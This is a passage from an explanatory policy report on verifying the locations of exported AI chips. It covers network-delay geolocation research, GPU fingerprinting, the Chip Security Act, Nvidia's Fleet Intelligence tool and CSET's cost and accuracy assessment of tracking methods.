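The researchers also tested 206 computers in Canada, Mexico, Cuba and Puerto Rico that falsely claimed to be in the mainland United States. All had an uncertainty above 1,000 km, so a 1,000 km threshold rejected every one, but it also rejected 5% of honest claimants even with 450 landmarks. Raising the threshold to 1,500 km reduced that to 2% but accepted about a tenth of the false claims. These were ordinary internet devices, so the results show how well the network measurements work but provide little evidence about the security of AI chips.

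More landmarks help mainly when some of them are close. *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation* (Cho, Weinberg and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that one-way delays above 30 ms depend more on routing and congestion than on distance. The researchers used a pool of 780 landmarks to check the claimed countries of 559 commercial VPN servers, which relay other people's internet traffic. Fourteen landmarks chosen at random gave the same verdict as the whole pool 90% of the time, and a well-chosen 32% of the pool matched it completely.

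*VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) locates computers without trusted landmarks. Each computer in a network measures its delay to randomly assigned partners, of which there were 40 to 80 in the experiments. The median error was 60 km on the Nym privacy network. In simulations without attackers, it was 103 km, and the system identified the correct country 92% of the time. Half of the computers had errors larger than the median, so these figures don't show the maximum distance between any one computer and its estimated location.

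Client Presence Verification (CPV) comes closest in form to verifiable multilateration. *Internet Location Verification* (2018) describes how three verifiers surrounding a claimed location use delays to test whether the claimant is inside their triangle. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) explains that CPV cannot tell where in the triangle the claimant is, so its precision depends on the triangle's size. The 2019 paper includes delay manipulation among the tactics that CPV's design considers, but Sheng and colleagues wrote that CPV assumes claimants cannot add delay.

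The chip proposals did not come directly from the work on radio sensors. Brass and Aarne do not cite Čapkun and Hubaux. The implementation memo cites CPV, VerLoc and BFT-PoLoc but not the 2005 or 2006 paper, and BFT-PoLoc's 60 references include neither paper. The chip proposals and the methods cited in the memo share verifiable multilateration's timing principle.

### Where the guarantee can fail

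Any limit below the vacuum speed of light assumes that the owner has no connection faster than the ones used to set the limit. A private link can break that assumption and make a chip seem closer than it is. IAPS found no published calculation of the resulting error, but its maximum can be calculated from the speeds. The fastest speed that Cho and colleagues measured between landmarks was 153 km per millisecond. If an authority used that as its limit and calculated a maximum distance of 1,000 km, the chip could be about 1,300 km away over perfectly direct fiber, and at most 1,960 km away at vacuum speed. Using the vacuum speed as the limit removes the assumption but wrongly rejects more chips. Landmarks close to the declared site reduce the number of wrong rejections. IAPS also suggested checking the route that the messages took, with help from network operators.

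Deliberate delay can mislead systems that estimate a chip's most likely position, because they interpret delay as the result of distance and ordinary network conditions. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which added delay moved the estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. The remedy is to set a maximum response time and treat any slower chip as possibly being in a forbidden country, a presumption that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also recommends. An honest owner with a poor connection would also fail this test, so the implementation memo advises repeating the measurements over hours or days and acting only on a consistent pattern.

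All these calculations also depend on honest landmarks. An attacker who controls one can make it report any delay, including an impossibly short one. In research that IAPS cites, manipulating a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 km. BFT-PoLoc handles this by discarding the lowest uncertainty values in each direction, one for each landmark that might be corrupt. This widens the area where an honest claimant might be. With 2% of landmarks corrupt, the system misclassified 12% of claimants. VerLoc withstood more corruption in simulations, where attackers needed over 20% of the computers to reduce its accuracy for honest ones and over 30% to get false locations accepted. Placing landmarks near suspected smuggling destinations improves the measurements, but IAPS warned that a hostile government could more easily tamper with landmarks inside its own country.

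Copied identity keys are the most serious of these weaknesses because a copy at the approved site can answer while the real chip operates anywhere in the world. As with cloned devices in verifiable multilateration, adding landmarks does not prevent this, and the standard remedy is again hardware that protects the key. According to Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Nvidia's current protections were not designed to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip.

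### Fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel proposed identifying each GPU by tiny manufacturing differences, much as Čapkun and Hubaux had suggested recognizing a radio by its signal. Their program makes the GPU's many processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint.

A fixed fingerprint would be as easy to copy as a password, so the program also takes a random number, called a seed, that changes which parts of each unit take part in the race and how long they wait. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many seeds. A landmark would later send an unused seed, time the reply and compare the fingerprint with the record.

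The test covered 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each. For each seed, eight runs served as the record and two as later checks. A single check identified the correct GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two checks raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay the same as chips age, change temperature or move between sites, or that they remain distinct across far more than 24 chips.

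Timing is a greater difficulty. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark has to subtract from the round trip to estimate distance. A 1% variation in the running time is 29 ms, equivalent to 2,900 km at fiber speed. To keep this error below 100 km, the landmark would have to know the running time to within 1 ms, or about 0.03%. An owner who made the program run faster could use the time saved to make the chip seem closer than it is, the same problem that radio verifiers faced when they had to assume a device's processing time. Tee and Happel acknowledge this, and they have not shown that an attacker couldn't simulate a chip's fingerprint without having the chip. They suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, so that an attacker who defeats the known ones still can't be sure of passing the next check.

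## Location checks in export control

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them there. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing capacity.

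Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways. It started the first estimate with indictments and news investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that allegedly went missing or went to China. It reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to about 530,000 by assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by their likely sales and adjusted for chips that bypass those sellers, which gave about 700,000. The final range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI considered detection rates from 10% to 80%.

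Chip designers often sell through intermediaries, which makes diversion easier. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the controls using licensing data, intelligence, industry tips and checks on customers abroad. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* that BIS has no idea which exported chips to investigate first. He argued that even knowing which country chips are in would identify those that very likely have not been smuggled.

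In one alleged case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Without a physical count, regular delay checks could have shown which chips were not responding from their declared locations.

### The Chip Security Act

U.S. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* on 8 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version a week later. Cotton's bill would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export.

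The House weakened this requirement in stages. The U.S. House of Representatives (2025) received a draft in August that already allowed a year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* on the legislative tracker wtfvote.us. In June, Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. The table compares Cotton's bill with that version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

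| | Cotton's bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | Any mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Deadline for this requirement | 180 days | One year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory for license holders | Optional part of the final rule |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
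| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |

The change in the first row matters most for delay-based location verification. Under the amendment, a mechanism can use software, firmware, hardware or physical security. The listed examples include audits at the customer's site and ping-based checks through a trusted landmark server. A US company, or another company that Commerce considers reliable, can also attest periodically that it still has all its chips. Commerce may choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so it could comply with the Act without using delay measurements for any chip.

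Commerce would have 210 days to report its plans to Congress, 270 days to propose rules and one year to issue final ones. If the Act became law in December 2026, the first requirements could therefore start as late as December 2027. Rehman (2026) calculated in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after passage. Rehman also objected that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without making them random. An owner who knows the date of an audit can move incriminating equipment beforehand.

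The amendment does not direct Commerce to require anything that may hinder a chip's operation. Its two examples are a kill switch, which disables a chip remotely, and geofencing, which stops it from working outside a permitted area. It also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or checks on chips that are inside the United States or not designed or marketed for AI data centers. These clauses limit only what the Act requires Commerce to do, not its other enforcement powers. The hardware clause also means that the location checks would depend on whatever protection chips already give their identity keys.

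Commerce could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, it found that they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills that senators were considering including in November. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December (Politico, quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Members of his committee, to which the Senate had referred Cotton's bill, wanted the measures in the year-end defense package. Negotiations were still under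 way, and the Act was not yet law.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia, which makes most of the AI chips in question, already has a tool that can report their locations. It announced the tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an option for customers who wanted to monitor GPUs across several data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that by May 2026 Nvidia was promoting it as a managed service, also available as an open-source project, for mapping a company's GPUs, monitoring their health and checking their integrity with cryptography.

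On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds, companies that rent GPUs to other businesses, to use its free tool, Fleet Intelligence, if they are outside the United States. Nvidia said the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits and currently covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. The company will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. The announcement came three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee.

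Fleet Intelligence uses server operating data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorized locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Nvidia gave no accuracy figure in its announcement and did not say who runs the servers that time the replies. Without those details, outsiders cannot judge how hard the system would be to deceive. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) lists other open questions: when the requirement starts, which GPU models it covers, what happens to a company that refuses, and whether BIS will receive data outside its audits.

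Fleet Intelligence could miss many smuggled chips because of the models it covers. It relies on attestation, a signed report by the chip about itself, and Nvidia supports this only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, according to a Tech Times report cited by Voltgrid News. Epoch AI estimated that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and that Hopper and Blackwell chips had roughly equal shares in 2025. The delay-based prototype described earlier ran on H100s, so the restriction may come from Nvidia's product rather than from the older chips.

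### CSET's assessment

Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the available methods in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026. They judged each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The methods were physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, which could use satellites, the networks a chip connects to, or reply times.

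Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. Video inspection, for example, costs less than a visit, but Avellar and Grunewald warned that an owner could stage the scene or fake the video feed with AI.

The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to choose between the two remaining methods, estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Ping-based checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. They also become relatively cheaper as the number of chips grows, because a server can time many chips while an inspector has to visit each site. The researchers therefore recommended a centralized ping-based system, with physical inspections to investigate suspicious results.

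According to Voltgrid News, CSET put the accuracy of ping-based checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which is too coarse to distinguish nearby data centers reliably. The checks also cannot show who is using a chip. CSET expected location verification to help by giving investigators leads and forcing smugglers to spend money on evasion. Feldgoise said the added cost might make some smugglers give up, but that nobody can know how many.

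CSET advised regulators to start by letting companies use any method that meets the four criteria. After a testing period, BIS could mandate the best approach or keep the choice open. One entity should be responsible for knowing where each chip belongs and reporting when it is elsewhere, even after several resales. This could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. Otherwise, a resale might leave nobody obliged to notice that the chip has moved.

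CSET recommended that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that collect reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip company that runs its own checks could lose sales by exposing its customers, so the advice applies to Fleet Intelligence if Nvidia operates the servers. Creating an independent operator would take some work. Avellar and Grunewald noted in 2026 that the United States had no system for accrediting outside export auditors and that BIS had a small budget and outdated technology.

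### What the servers would cost

CSET called the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial", while IAPS had described delay-based checks as relatively cheap in 2024. The cost of the landmarks depends mainly on how many the system needs. IAPS first expected several dozen at most, and its later estimate was 100 to 500. Assuming that each server costs about $25,000 a year, the totals are:

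| Landmark servers | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 36 | $0.9 million |
| 100 | $2.5 million |
| 500 | $12.5 million |

A budget of under $1 million would pay for three dozen servers but not for the larger network, which would give tighter distance limits.

Even $12.5 million is less than 3% of the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027. But servers are only part of the expense, because CSET's proposed system also needs an operator, records of where each chip belongs and inspectors to follow up leads. Chip companies would have to maintain the software, and data center owners would have to let the landmarks' messages through their firewalls.

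### Objections and replies

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, they privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

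Foster's recollection is weak evidence on its own, because he supports the bill and nobody has corroborated his account. The H100 prototype and Fleet Intelligence are better evidence that chips can report the information needed to locate them. Neither shows that a large system could withstand smugglers who try to defeat it, so it is still fair to call its security "untested".

In 2025, Nvidia publicly objected that kill switches and backdoors (hidden means of access) would give hackers a way into its chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A delay check needs neither, because the chip only has to sign a reply. But the concern has some basis, because the IAPS implementation memo suggests that chips could slow down or switch off after failing location checks, once testing has shown the system to be accurate and secure.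 A mistaken result could then shut down an honest customer's data center. Huizenga's amendment does not direct Commerce to require such a feature.

Foreign customers may still dislike having to answer to an American regulator. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the question of whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in US technology. China has also objected to the wider package. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the effort to add three chip measures to the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

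A delay check shows which chip responded and roughly where it is, but not what work it is doing. The larger privacy concern is that the amendment would let Commerce keep a database of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. Commerce would have to explain how its rules apply in countries with data privacy or data localization laws, and allow flexibility where those laws require it. Customers might also benefit, because Commerce would have to tell Congress whether it recommends looser export restrictions for chips with security mechanisms.

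Some companies may accept that exchange. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. He also worried that the new export rules could end up "vilifying an entire region" and slow sales to properly vetted customers.

A smuggler can avoid delay checks by keeping a chip offline, but a registry can show that the chip is overdue, and BIS can ask its last known owner for an explanation. The IAPS memo proposes requiring owners to report events such as resale and decommissioning, so that an honest owner's chip does not disappear from the records. Under Huizenga's amendment, Commerce could also require companies to tell BIS if a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries and is not repaired within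 an allowed time. An honest owner that keeps a data center offline for security could use on-site audits instead. These measures can show that a chip is missing, but finding it still requires an investigation.

Location checks are least useful when the chip never moves. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, and every check will correctly show that they are in Malaysia. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might serve a US company's regional customers or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Epoch AI's April 2026 smuggling estimate does not count remote rentals by Chinese companies, which were generally legal at the time.

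BIS addressed this gap separately in November 2026 with remote-access rules meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Companies now need a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Nvidia said it would apply the rules worldwide and supported legislation to give them a firmer legal basis.

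Enforcing limits on remote use requires information about customers, which timing measurements cannot supply. Avellar and Grunewald recommended checking who owns a company before selling it chips, and comparing its declared purpose with public records of its business. Cloud providers could make similar comparisons for customers who rent their GPUs.
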